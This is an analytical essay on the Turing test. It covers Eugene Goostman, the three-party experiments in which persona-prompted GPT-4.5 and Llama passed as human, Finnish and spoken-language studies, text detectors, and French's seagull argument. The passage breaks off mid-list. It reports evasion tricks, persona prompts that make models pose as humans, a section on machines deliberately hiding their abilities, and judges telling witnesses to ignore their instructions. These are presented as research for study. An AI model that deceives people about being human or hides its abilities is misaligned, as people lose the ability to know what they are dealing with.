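In June 2014, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each had five-minute typed conversations with five programs, talking to a person at the same time as each program. Ten judges (33%) mistook Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old from Odesa, for a human.

Warwick, who used Turing's 30% as the pass mark, called this the first pass. He thought earlier claims did not count because this event had more simultaneous comparisons, was independently verified and set no topics in advance. By the same mark, though, Weintraub's program had passed in 1991, when five of ten judges took it for a human. A version of the chatbot Cleverbot had won 59% of 1,334 votes at a festival in India in 2011, although most of them came from the audience.

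The margin was also small. If two of the ten judges had changed their minds, the figure would have been 27%. With only 30 judges, the rate among similar people could be between about 19% and 51%.

Goostman's programmers deliberately made him 13, an age at which a boy can know some things without being expected to know everything. English wasn't his first language, so judges could also forgive mistakes in grammar. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, Goostman said "Something between 2 and 4" and suggested three. He gave the same answer for an ant. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Goostman said he couldn't choose right now and asked where Aaronson was from.

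These answers would be strange from a real 13-year-old, in any language. They fool a judge who has only a few minutes and puts each one down to youth, poor English or cheek. Kurzweil would have gained from a genuine pass because of his bet, but he refused to count this one, partly because the boy's age and language restricted the conversation. In Knibbs's *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, the computer scientist Joseph Bonneau similarly says that a program could easily "pass" by posing as someone who speaks only Bengali to judges who speak only English.

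### How weak programs get through

Short sessions and evasion both help a program avoid detection, and the combination helps most. Suppose, with invented figures, that each question has a 30% chance of exposing a program. It will go undetected through five questions about 17% of the time, but through 20 questions less than 0.1% of the time. If changing the subject or making a joke cuts the risk to 10% a question, those figures rise to 59% and 12%. In practice, the program would probably do worse over 20 questions, because a judge who doesn't mind one change of subject may become suspicious after the fifth.

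A persona makes this much worse by changing what counts as a mistake. If the judge accepts every wrong answer as something the character might say, the risk of detection per question falls to zero, however many questions the judge asks. The persona also gives the program fewer things to get right. Goostman could avoid almost any subject by saying he was only a boy, whereas a program posing as an adult accountant would need to know some accounting.

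Some judges may hardly be trying. In a three-party test, a judge who guesses will pick the machine as the human half the time. If 60% of judges guess and the other 40% always identify the machine correctly, the machine wins 30% of the time, the figure in Turing's forecast, without fooling anyone who was paying attention. A win rate therefore means little unless we know how carefully the judges were working.

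Judges who make an effort can still go wrong because of their beliefs about machines. The judge in Boston knew that machines can store a lot of facts, and drew the wrong conclusion about Clay. Even a psychiatrist interviewing one of Colby's real patients remarked that the patient seemed "somewhat like a put-on". Program designers can easily exploit such beliefs through details that have little to do with intelligence, such as spelling and typing speed. Shieber mentions programs that inserted random typing errors, and the Loebner rules controlled typing speed so that fast answers would not reveal which contestants were programs.

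These beliefs also change as people use new programs. A judge who had never used a chatbot might find ELIZA impressive, while one who knew how it worked would probably identify it as a program within a minute. The same program could therefore score differently in another decade.

### Is it only a test of gullibility?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2014 that Goostman's success showed how easily we can fool others. He repeated the complaint in 2025 after a language model passed, calling the test one "of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence" in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. He also quoted Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence."

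If judges accept weak programs about as often as they would accept strong ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a pass is almost no evidence that the program is strong. This is a good description of what happened with Weintraub's program and Goostman.

How easily judges are fooled depends on who they are and what they are allowed to do. According to Shieber, computer experts could easily pick out all six programs at the 1991 contest, where half of the official judges took the winner for a person. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which can test knowledge even if a lenient examiner passes everyone. Marcus himself writes that fooling people briefly is not the same as fooling "a trained judge for hours", which suggests he thinks a trained judge would be harder to fool.

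He also says he wouldn't care much even if the bar were higher, so better judging would not persuade him. That is a separate objection, about whether imitating people takes intelligence at all, and the history of easily fooled judges doesn't settle it.

### What better designs can fix

Adding a human witness corrects for judges who are generally too suspicious or too trusting, but a persona can still excuse a machine's bad answers. Goostman's judges had a human witness each time, and a third of them still took the chatbot for a person, perhaps because an adult's sensible answers don't prove that a boy who answers badly is a machine. A real 13-year-old from Odesa would have made a better comparison, since he could presumably answer simple questions that Goostman got wrong, such as how many legs a camel has. But matching the witness to the persona isn't enough if the judges can't ask questions.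 Colby compared PARRY with real paranoid patients, and his experts did no better than chance because they couldn't question either one.

Experimenters can also include a program that they know to be weak, as Colby did with RANDOM-PARRY and as recent teams have done with ELIZA. If judges take the weak program for human about as often as the new one, the experimenters know that the new one's score reflects inattentive judges or lenient rules, though the comparison doesn't fix either problem. If the judges do catch the weak program, that shows only that they can recognize that program's tricks. A judge who notices ELIZA repeating sentences might still believe a program that invents a charming family.

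Training judges is the best way to counter evasion. Trained judges know that a change of subject can be a trick, and they can return to the question or type gibberish, as Weintraub recommended. Marcus thinks Goostman's misdirection becomes obvious and even irritating once you understand how such programs work. Training would also correct some false beliefs, such as that nobody can know a lot about Shakespeare.

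However, training helps judges little if they can't ask questions, as the computer scientists found when they read PARRY's transcripts. Training can also make the test less relevant to intelligence. An expert who knows that a program overuses a certain phrase may catch it every time, even if the program reasons well. This may be a good reason to use judges who are not experts on machines, as Turing wanted. A sensible compromise would be to teach judges how to follow up an evasive answer without telling them the habits of the program they will test.

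Longer sessions reduce the role of luck and let the judge check whether a witness remembers what it said earlier. But time is a poor measure of how thoroughly a judge questions a witness. Interviews with Colby's patients lasted 30 to 40 minutes, while two of the interviews with PARRY ended after 14 and 16 exchanges. None of the interviewers was trying to expose a program, so with more time they might only have recorded more symptoms.

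## What happened when large language models took the test?

The first big experiments with language models used two-party tests. In 2023, an online game called "Human or Not" paired each player with an anonymous partner for a two-minute chat, after which the player guessed whether the partner was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

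Players mistook bots for people in 40% of games against bots. Since 68% of all guesses were correct, players must have recognised real people as human more than 68% of the time, much more often than they called bots human. The rules also favoured the bots. Players had to take strict turns, with limits on the length of each message and the time for writing it. The designers gave the bots backstories, slang, deliberate mistakes and the option of leaving mid-game.

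Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each judge five minutes with a single witness, either a person or one of three programs. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. In a two-party test, the relevant benchmark is how often judges call real people human, not 50%. Judges called the real people human more often than they did GPT-4, so by that standard they could still tell the two apart to some extent.

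Three-party tests were much harder for the models of that time. In Temtsin and colleagues' study, for example, judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. A model had to do well in this design before anyone could say that judges couldn't tell it from a person when comparing the two side by side.

### The three-party experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first such test that a language model passed. Jones and Bergen released the results as a preprint in March 2025 and published them, with a further study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

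The researchers recruited 126 psychology students, who took part for course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average age was 21 for the students and 39 for the Prolific group. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two conversations side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app, and sent the first message in each. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, the judge chose which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

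The two groups played 1,023 games between them. The median conversation contained eight messages, so a judge typically saw about four replies from each witness.

Four systems played the machine. Jones and Bergen hoped that two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, would pass. They included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a modern copy of ELIZA for comparison. In a basic prompt, they told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. The prompt also included the rules, recent news and other things that the participants would know.

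In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the version for the paid workers. This prompt tells the model to be a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is a bit nerdy and doesn't try very hard to seem human. Most replies should have fewer than five words, with no final full stop and no apostrophes. The software then delayed each message according to its length, so the model wouldn't seem to type too fast.

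Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these two models because they had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. This was legitimate because the main experiment used new games, but results for a prompt and models selected for their ability to pass don't show how an ordinary chatbot would do.

The win rates were as follows:

| Machine witness | Students | Paid workers | Both groups |
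|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% (185 of 254) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (139 of 247) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 35% (50 of 141) |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% (31 of 133) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 22% (27 of 125) |

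(Jones and Bergen give 36% for GPT-4.5 without a persona and 21% for GPT-4o. The counts work out slightly differently, but nothing depends on it.)

The students were better judges than the paid workers against every system, and the gap was largest for the two Llama versions. With its persona prompt, Llama scored a little below 50% against the students and well above it against the workers, so its overall 56% averages two quite different results. A difference that big would arise by chance only about once in 400 times. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about campus slang or where to get lunch. But the students were also much younger than the workers and took part for credit instead of money, so it's hard to be sure of the reason.

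### Why a pass needs a control

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. A system therefore failed only if judges picked out the human more often than guessing could plausibly explain. By convention, a result is significant if guessing would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

If a machine passes whenever its win rate isn't significantly below 50%, a pass means only that the experiment failed to find a difference, and small experiments often fail to find one. For example, three wins in ten games isn't significantly below 50%, because judges who were guessing would give the machine three wins or fewer about 17% of the time. Even a machine that fools hardly anyone can therefore pass if the experimenters stop early enough.

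GPT-4.5 without its persona won 32 of 76 games against the paid workers, or 42%. It technically passed because that rate is not significantly below 50%, but it would have failed if the experiment had been twice as large and the win rate had stayed the same. The students identified both models without a persona as machines significantly more often than chance, and Jones and Bergen sensibly concluded that neither robustly passes without one.

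Judges who guess will also produce a null result, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a weak program, for comparison. The same judges, using the same software, picked the human over ELIZA in 102 of 133 games, which they could not plausibly have done by guessing. They must have been making some effort, and the format must have given them enough information to detect at least one machine.

However, ELIZA is a control for large differences, not small ones. A bathroom scale that can tell a dog from a horse may still be useless for telling whether the dog has lost weight. Consider Llama's 49 wins out of 108 against the students. The true rate among similar judges could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. At the lower end, judges would be picking the right witness almost two times in three, and it would be odd to say that they couldn't tell the difference. (The paper gives a P-value of 0.08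 for this result, but the accompanying z-score of −0.96 implies about 0.17. It isn't significant either way.)

The result for GPT-4.5 with its persona is much stronger because guessing would almost never produce it. Judges chose it over the real person in 73% of 254 games, and the true rate is probably between 67% and 78%. Each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 at most once, so a few gullible people couldn't have inflated the figure by playing repeatedly. The rate was also significantly above 50% in each of the two groups.

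Jones and Bergen know of no proposed pass mark as strict as requiring a machine to beat 50%. They tested it partly because it gives a positive finding to rely on.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

In the five-minute games, judges facing Llama tended to be more accurate in longer conversations, which suggested that more time might help them. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study with 205 new paid workers and 396 games of 15 minutes each, which judges couldn't finish early. The median conversation had 22 messages, so judges had nearly three times as much to read. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead.

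Here are the win rates for paid workers in both versions, with the persona prompt for the language models:

| Machine witness | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 76% (GPT-4.5) | 59% (GPT-5, 89 of 150) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 65% | 56% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% (16 of 95) |

Both language models passed again, since neither scored below 50%. After a correction for testing more than one hypothesis, GPT-5's 59% was only just significantly above 50%, and Llama's 56% was not significantly above it.

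Jones and Bergen conclude that their original findings were not a product of time pressure. This seems right about passing, but all three win rates were lower in the longer games. We can't learn much from the first row, where the model changed. Llama and ELIZA were the same in both studies, and their win rates fell by 9 and 11 points. Neither drop is significant by itself, and the judges in the later study may have had more experience with chatbots. Still, both drops fit the common-sense expectation that judges do better with more time.

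Llama's 56% win rate after 15 minutes might mean that judges had reached their limit and couldn't tell it from a person. But a win rate that starts above 50% and falls as judges improve has to pass through 50%, so judges might instead have stopped being misled and not yet started getting the answer right. Only longer games could show which explanation is correct.

### Would better judges have caught the machines?

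When the preprint came out, Marcus wrote that the paper was not entirely convincing to anyone who read the fine print, a point he credited to the researcher Toby Ord. Marcus thought the test's standard was too low because the judges had no training and only a few minutes.

The 15-minute study answers part of this objection. Someone who thought that five minutes was the whole problem should now raise their estimate of how long a test the models can pass. But 15 minutes is far short of the "hours" that Marcus had in mind, and the judges in the second version were no better trained than those in the first. Jones and Bergen accept this and suggest that future experiments could last an hour or more, recruit experts in AI or psychology, reward correct answers and let judges practise with feedback.

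The students received course credit and the workers were paid whether or not they were right, so some of them probably didn't try very hard. But careless judging pulls every win rate towards 50%, which raises ELIZA's and lowers that of GPT-4.5, which scored far above 50%.

We can put a rough limit on the size of this effect. Suppose every attentive judge caught ELIZA. Then all of ELIZA's wins came from judges who were guessing, and since guessers choose the machine half the time, about 47% of judges must have been guessing. If the same proportion guessed in the games with GPT-4.5, the attentive judges must have chosen it over the real person about 93% of the time to produce the overall 73%. On the same assumptions, they would have chosen Llama about 62% of the time. So if a reward only made careless judges pay attention, both models would have won more often.

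Rewarding judges for correct answers might also make them think harder about what to ask. Rahimov and colleagues paid such a bonus in their two-chat design, and 71% of their judges caught a model with a persona prompt. But their model had 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the Llama in this experiment had 405 billion, so we can learn very little about bonuses from comparing the two experiments.

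The evidence on whether training helps judges is mixed. In the exit survey, judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were not consistently more accurate than the others. This is slightly surprising if expertise makes the machines easy to catch, but using chatbots isn't the same as practising how to detect them. The most accurate judges were those who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, which anyone could learn to do in a minute. Jones and Bergen warn that the technique may not explain their success, since the people who thought of it may have been better judges in other ways. Teaching the technique to a randomly chosen half of the judges could settle the question.

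I would therefore be wrong to be confident about how a trained judge would do.

 Nobody has yet run the hours-long test with trained judges that Marcus describes, and the results so far are compatible with either outcome.

### Did ELIZA beat ChatGPT?

Marcus also wrote that ChatGPT "gets beaten by ELIZA" without a persona prompt. Each program competed against human witnesses in separate games, not against the other. ELIZA won 31 of 133 games and GPT-4o won 27 of 125, a difference of less than two percentage points. If the two were equally convincing, a gap at least that large would appear about three times in four, so it would be fairer to say that they tied.

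The remark is also true only of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 12 points higher than ELIZA. The difference wasn't significant among the students or the workers alone, but when the two groups are pooled, a gap that size would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The tie with ELIZA isn't much of a guide to what GPT-4o can do, though it is an embarrassing result for a model that can write essays and computer programs, since ELIZA is a keyword-matching program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen never gave GPT-4o the persona prompt in this experiment, and they report that judges in an earlier two-party test called it human 77% of the time when it had one. Some judges also chose ELIZA for reasons unrelated to its abilities, such as the belief that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

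### A test in Finnish

Jones and Bergen's participants all played in English, the language with the most text for models to learn from. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is much less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. Before collecting any data, they registered a prediction that judges would identify the machine more often than chance.

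Segersven and Henttonen ran the test in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. The judge typed a question, which went to a human and to the model, and both answers appeared together. Judges had to ask at least three questions before giving a verdict, and they asked about five on average. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. The prompt told the machine to be a Finnish adult under 36 who writes casually and sometimes forgets things. This answers one worry about the American experiment, that clever researchers had done the hard part for the machine by writing its persona.

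In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The prediction failed and the model passed.

With so few games, though, this is weak evidence that judges can't tell the difference. Of the judges who decided, 52% were right, but the true figure could be from about 35% to 68%. The experiment had no weak program like ELIZA to show that the judges could recognize a machine at all. The software also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that judges might have used. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge they don't know how much this mattered.

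Although the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, they don't clearly meet Marcus's demand for longer tests. Each participant judged one game while acting as the human witness in another, and there were only five questions. Judges in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute tests probably sent each witness about twice as many messages.

Di Maio and colleagues changed the design more radically, putting 17 people and 19 language models into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Each person and model had to say which of the others were human, without knowing how many humans were in the room. People still sometimes took models for humans, but the 50% standard doesn't apply because a judge could label all of the others human, or none.

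### Machines that speak

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded 28 people talking to these systems in Chinese or English, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. Other people then listened to the recordings in an online game and said whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. By September 2025, 397 listeners had made 2,968 judgements.

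None of the nine systems came close to passing. Listeners called them human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, whereas they called real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Listeners were right about 84% of the recordings with one of the systems and 73% of all recordings. The overall figure includes a third type of recording, in which software read out a script for two speakers, and these fooled listeners more often.

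The researchers had made the task harder for listeners by evening out the pauses, leaving out recordings in which the machine identified itself as a machine, and excluding many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because the machines couldn't interrupt. The listeners could still tell which speakers were machines. When other people rated the recordings in detail, they scored the machines close to humans for logic and memory, but much lower for rhythm, emotion and hesitation. The machines also agreed with everything and apologised too much.

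The systems in these experiments may well be able to pass in text and not in speech, but the two tests differ in more than the voice. Li and colleagues' listeners couldn't ask questions, heard one conversation at a time and earned points for correct answers. The machines also had much simpler instructions, such as to act as a friend who had just come back from Europe. GPT-4o didn't do well in Jones and Bergen's text test with simple instructions either. These were systems from 2025, so the result may already be out of date.

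Unlike Jones and Bergen, Li and colleagues found that experience helped. The listeners who knew most about AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew least. This somewhat supports Marcus's view that better judges would be harder to fool, at least in spoken tests.

### What does "indistinguishable" mean?

Jones and Bergen write that a machine with a 50% win rate in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human. If the messages of humans and machines followed the same patterns, no judge could do better than 50% in the long run. So one way to check the claim is to give the same conversations to a different judge.

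Hager and colleagues used programs as new judges, giving them 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. Each pair contained one conversation with a human witness and one with a machine. The programs had to identify which was which from the transcripts alone, without asking questions.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
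| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time. It was almost always right when the machine had no persona prompt. These pairs included ELIZA, which it identified as the machine every time. Against machines with the persona prompt, it was right only 59% of the time, which is still better than guessing would plausibly produce in 271 pairs but too low to rely on.

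GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, did much better. It was right 89% of the time, and the persona prompt made little difference. Detectors of this kind estimate how likely a language model is to produce each word, and treat very predictable text as a sign of a machine. GPTZero had the most trouble with ELIZA, which isn't a language model, and got only 59% of those pairs right. Telling a model to drop its apostrophes and talk about video games seems to change its style enough to mislead people, but to leave statistical traces they don't notice.

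The conversations were therefore distinguishable, but Jones and Bergen's judges couldn't pick out the human in the time they had. That result depends on the judges as well as the machines.

The human judges also noticed a real difference between people and machines with a persona, but they attached the labels the wrong way round. They were right only 40% of the time against these machines, so reversing their verdicts would have given 60% accuracy, slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. Likewise, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is strong evidence that it could pass for a person, but not that it behaved just like one.

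(Jones and Bergen have a reasonable reply, which is that people differ too. If two humans competed as witnesses, judges might well prefer one of them most of the time, and nobody would say that this person had failed to be human.)

The detection results also have limits. The best language-model judges were released after the models they were judging, and their training data may have included some of those models' writing. A newer witness might be harder for them to detect. The transcripts also come from people who were trying to expose a machine, so they may contain more clues than an ordinary chat would. Detecting machines in text doesn't guarantee detecting them in speech. None of the nine general-purpose AI models that Li and colleagues tried as judges matched the human listeners' 73%, although a model they trained for the task reached 96%.

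## Does passing show intelligence or only humanlikeness?

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real person. Whether that shows intelligence depends on what the judges were looking for, and the transcripts contain a good deal of evidence about this.

### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' strategies in the five-minute games into categories. A game could fall into more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

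| Strategy | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job | 61% |
| Social and emotional questions, such as asking for opinions or jokes | 50% |
| Asking directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Questions about the witness's surroundings, such as the weather or the game's interface | 13% |
| Questions testing knowledge or reasoning | 12% |

Turing expected judges to ask about things like chess and arithmetic, but in nearly nine games out of ten the judge asked nothing that tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), though many could offer only a gut feeling.

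They also had very little text to judge from. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *HAL* and excluded every game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which removed half of the 1,116 games in their data. It's hard to show much intelligence in 50 words, or to notice that it is missing.

Judges tended to do worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences. People have written a great deal about both, and Jones and Bergen suggest that such answers are easy for models to imitate because they learned from that writing. The students asked more logic and maths questions than the paid workers, who preferred to ask about emotions or get the witness to say something taboo. That can't be the only reason the students were better judges, because they did better with all but one of the strategies.

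Judges were correct more often when they cited how a witness handled questions, such as always answering with another question, or a witness's ignorance than when they gave other kinds of reasons. One judge chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know."

Suppose a judge asks both witnesses for the capital of Burkina Faso. One replies "Ouagadougou" and the other "no idea lol". The first witness would get the mark in Turing's oral examination, but a sensible judge in this game picks the second as the human, because many people don't know the answer and nearly all language models do.

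### A test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than measuring intelligence directly. In 1950, the most obvious difference between machines and people was that machines lacked intelligence, so a machine had to be intelligent to seem human. Now that machines are good at facts and calculation, judges look for other differences.

Suppose a village pub serves only locals. As long as all outsiders speak the language badly, the landlord can identify them by their grammar, so anyone he serves must speak it well. Once outsiders learn to speak it fluently, he starts listening for local slang instead. Getting a drink is then evidence of knowing the slang, and a visitor with perfect grammar may be refused.

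Jones and Bergen add that the test doesn't measure humanlikeness directly either. Judges can only compare each witness with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human, for example, because they thought an AI wouldn't be sarcastic. This also explains how a machine can beat real people at seeming human, since it has to match the judge's expectations and real people often don't.

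Jones and Bergen think that in the three-party design, a machine can't match those expectations just through superficial tricks such as typing in lower case. To reach 50%, it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. A superficial mistake could still make it fail.

This reply doesn't settle the question, because a machine can beat an intelligent person at something that doesn't require intelligence. If a judge takes sloppy punctuation as a sign of a human, for example, a sloppy program will beat a careful typist. The human witnesses had no reason to know which details would persuade the judges, whereas the researchers had chosen the machine's persona because it did well in earlier games. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have equalled GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

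Some evidence suggests that tricks of style help but are not enough. In Rahimov and colleagues' two-chat experiment, a persona prompt helped a very small language model, but judges still caught it in 71% of games. The design was different, so we can't compare that result directly with GPT-4.5's. Still, it suggests that the larger models had something the small one lacked, such as the ability to keep up a sensible conversation in the style the prompt asked for.

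Seeming human also takes some abilities that most people would count as part of intelligence. A machine pretending to be an ordinary 19-year-old has to follow the conversation, recognise a joke and estimate what a 19-year-old would know. Claiming never to have heard of Paris would look as odd as reciting the population of Ouagadougou. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now regard social intelligence as the human quality that is hardest for machines to imitate. But a question like "how's your day going?" is only an easy test of it.

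### Who gets the credit for the persona?

Neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama passed reliably without the persona prompt. One could therefore argue that the researchers deserve the credit for passing, since the models merely followed their instructions.

Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system depends on somebody's instructions, including ELIZA, whose programmer wrote all its rules. A language model with no instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to act human without a prompt, and it would be strange if that made the pass more impressive.

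Following the prompt is also an ability. ELIZA would look for keywords in the same description of a nerdy teenager, while GPT-4.5 could use it to give suitable answers to questions the prompt's writers had not foreseen. GPT-4.5 deserves credit for a convincing performance even though the prompt described the persona, just as an actor does when the director has explained the part.

However, whoever wrote the persona prompt also deserves some of the credit, because besides assigning a persona, it told the model how long its replies should be and which punctuation to leave out. The basic prompt already gave the models the goal of seeming human. An intelligent person with that goal might have worked out that long, polite and well-punctuated answers were a bad idea, but the models usually didn't. Benjamin Bergen said in an interview with UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be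 less able to work out what that takes.

That may be changing. In the small Finnish experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 passed by playing a casual, slightly forgetful young Finn, a character it had suggested itself, although the researchers still had to think of asking it for a prompt.

This dispute matters to someone who takes a pass as evidence of intelligence, because the prompt supplied part of the answer to the problem that the test sets. People worried about fraud needn't care who wrote the prompt, since a fraudster can write one or copy it.

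### Machines that hide their abilities

A model can fail a Turing test because it wasn't given a persona, even if it is as capable as one that passes. GPT-4.5 won about twice as often with the persona as without it, though its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both sets of games. A failure may therefore be a false negative, where the machine has the ability in question but the test doesn't detect it.

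Turing foresaw a version of this problem. Critics had suggested that a judge could expose a machine by setting it sums, which it would do too well. He replied that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. He also noticed that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. In the same way, a machine might think differently from a man and so do badly at imitating one. He called this a strong objection, but he thought it would not matter if a machine could play the game well.

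That is a fair defence of a pass, but it also means that a failure is poor evidence of a lack of intelligence. If incapable systems and capable systems that don't try to hide their abilities both fail almost every time, the likelihood ratio of a failure is close to 1.

Kabbach thinks humanlike mistakes are essential to the test, and contrasts Turing's aim of modelling the ordinary human mind with the "artificial smartness" that language models are built to provide. For example, people are supposed to spell perfectly, but hardly anyone does, so a program that never misspells a word is smart but not normal. Kabbach concludes that models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass, because customers have little use for a machine that makes mistakes.

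The results support half of this. Judges did usually identify the models that had only basic instructions. But Kabbach also expected that copying normal mistakes would be a serious scientific challenge, since a machine would have to make the mistakes that ordinary people make, not just any mistakes. For short games, a persona prompt was enough. The detection program GPTZero could still recognise most of the models, but the imitation was good enough for the human judges.

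Kabbach also argues that the human witnesses, who are trying to convince a judge that they are human, may behave as they think a normal person would rather than as they normally do. If so, a machine that does well has matched how people act when they are trying to seem normal. This is a good reason not to treat even the human half of the transcripts as a sample of everyday conversation.

### French's seagulls

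The cognitive scientist Robert French made the best-known argument about false negatives in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone has seen are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they propose a test. They will watch a seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another. If they can never tell which is which, they will conclude that the machine flies.

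Anything that passes the philosophers' test can certainly fly, but an aeroplane, a helicopter, a bat or a hummingbird would fail because none of them moves quite like a seagull. The philosophers have invented a test for flying like a Nordic seagull. French thought that Turing had similarly invented a test for thinking like a human being, specifically one from a particular culture.

He also proposed questions that would expose almost any machine. The questions depend on what he called subcognitive processes, the network of unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster if they have just seen "bread", although they don't notice the difference.

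In one of French's rating games, the judge invents words and asks how good they would be as names for various things, on a scale from 0 to 10. His examples included "Flugblogs" as a breakfast cereal and as air-filled bags worn on the feet for walking on water, and "Flugly" as a child's teddy bear and as a glamorous film star. Nobody has learned the answers to these questions, but people tend to agree that "Flugblogs" sounds like a terrible cereal, perhaps because it reminds them of words like "ugly" and "blob".

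Before the test, the judge puts the questions to a large number of people and works out the average answers. The judge then asks both witnesses and picks the one whose ratings are closer to the averages. The figures below are invented:

| Name | Average of many people | Human witness | Machine without human associations | Model trained on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flugblogs", a cereal | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
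| "Flugblogs", bags for walking on water | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| "Flugly", a teddy bear | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| "Flugly", a film star | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total distance from the average** | | **6** | **15** | **2** |

The machine without human associations is 15 points away from the averages and the person only 6, so the judge correctly identifies the machine. French thought any machine, however intelligent, would be caught this way unless it had experienced the world as people do.

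### Has training on human text answered French?

French was writing about machines whose makers would have had to supply these associations by hand. Language models learn associations between words from the writing of millions of people. A model trained on text containing "ugly", "blob" and thousands of brand names has very likely learned something about which names sound appetising.

The last column shows how French's method could fail as a result. One person's answers will usually be some distance from the average because of personal quirks, perhaps from a childhood dog called Flugly. A model that has learned from many people might be closer to the average than any one of them, and a judge who follows French's rule would then pick the model over the person. The judge could look for answers that are suspiciously close to the average, but a model can also add quirks if its prompt asks for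 them.

Nobody in Jones and Bergen's study seems to have played French's rating games, so this is partly speculation. The nearest evidence is that judges who relied on questions about human experiences were among the least successful, though French would have expected a machine with no body or childhood to have trouble with such questions.

Training on text has therefore weakened French's prediction that only something with a human life could pass. He may still be partly right, because subtle statistical differences between people and machines remain, as GPTZero's success shows. He expected that a judge could find these differences by asking the right questions, but so far software has been much better than people at finding them.

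French's seagull example still shows that intelligent things can fail the test, whether or not language models pass. It also shows how much the test depends on time and place. "Blog" wasn't a word in 1990, so people today would probably fail if they were judged against French's original averages.

### Making a model more humanlike on purpose

If humanlikeness and intelligence are different, it should be possible to increase one without the other. Hasan and colleagues at the University of Rochester ran something close to a test of this, although their aim was to build more realistic chatbots for purposes such as training doctors.

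They started with the 557 longer games from Jones and Bergen's data:

1. GPT-5 read each pair of conversations, guessed which witness was human and gave its reasons. Hasan and colleagues reduced 2,735 reasons to 32 traits, such as making small typing errors.
2. GPT-5 then rated every witness on each trait, and a simple statistical formula learned how to weight the ratings. The formula could tell people from machines 77% of the time, and did just as well with only 16 of the traits.
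3. Eight language models wrote 12,600 conversations between a doctor and a patient, and the formula scored them for humanlikeness.
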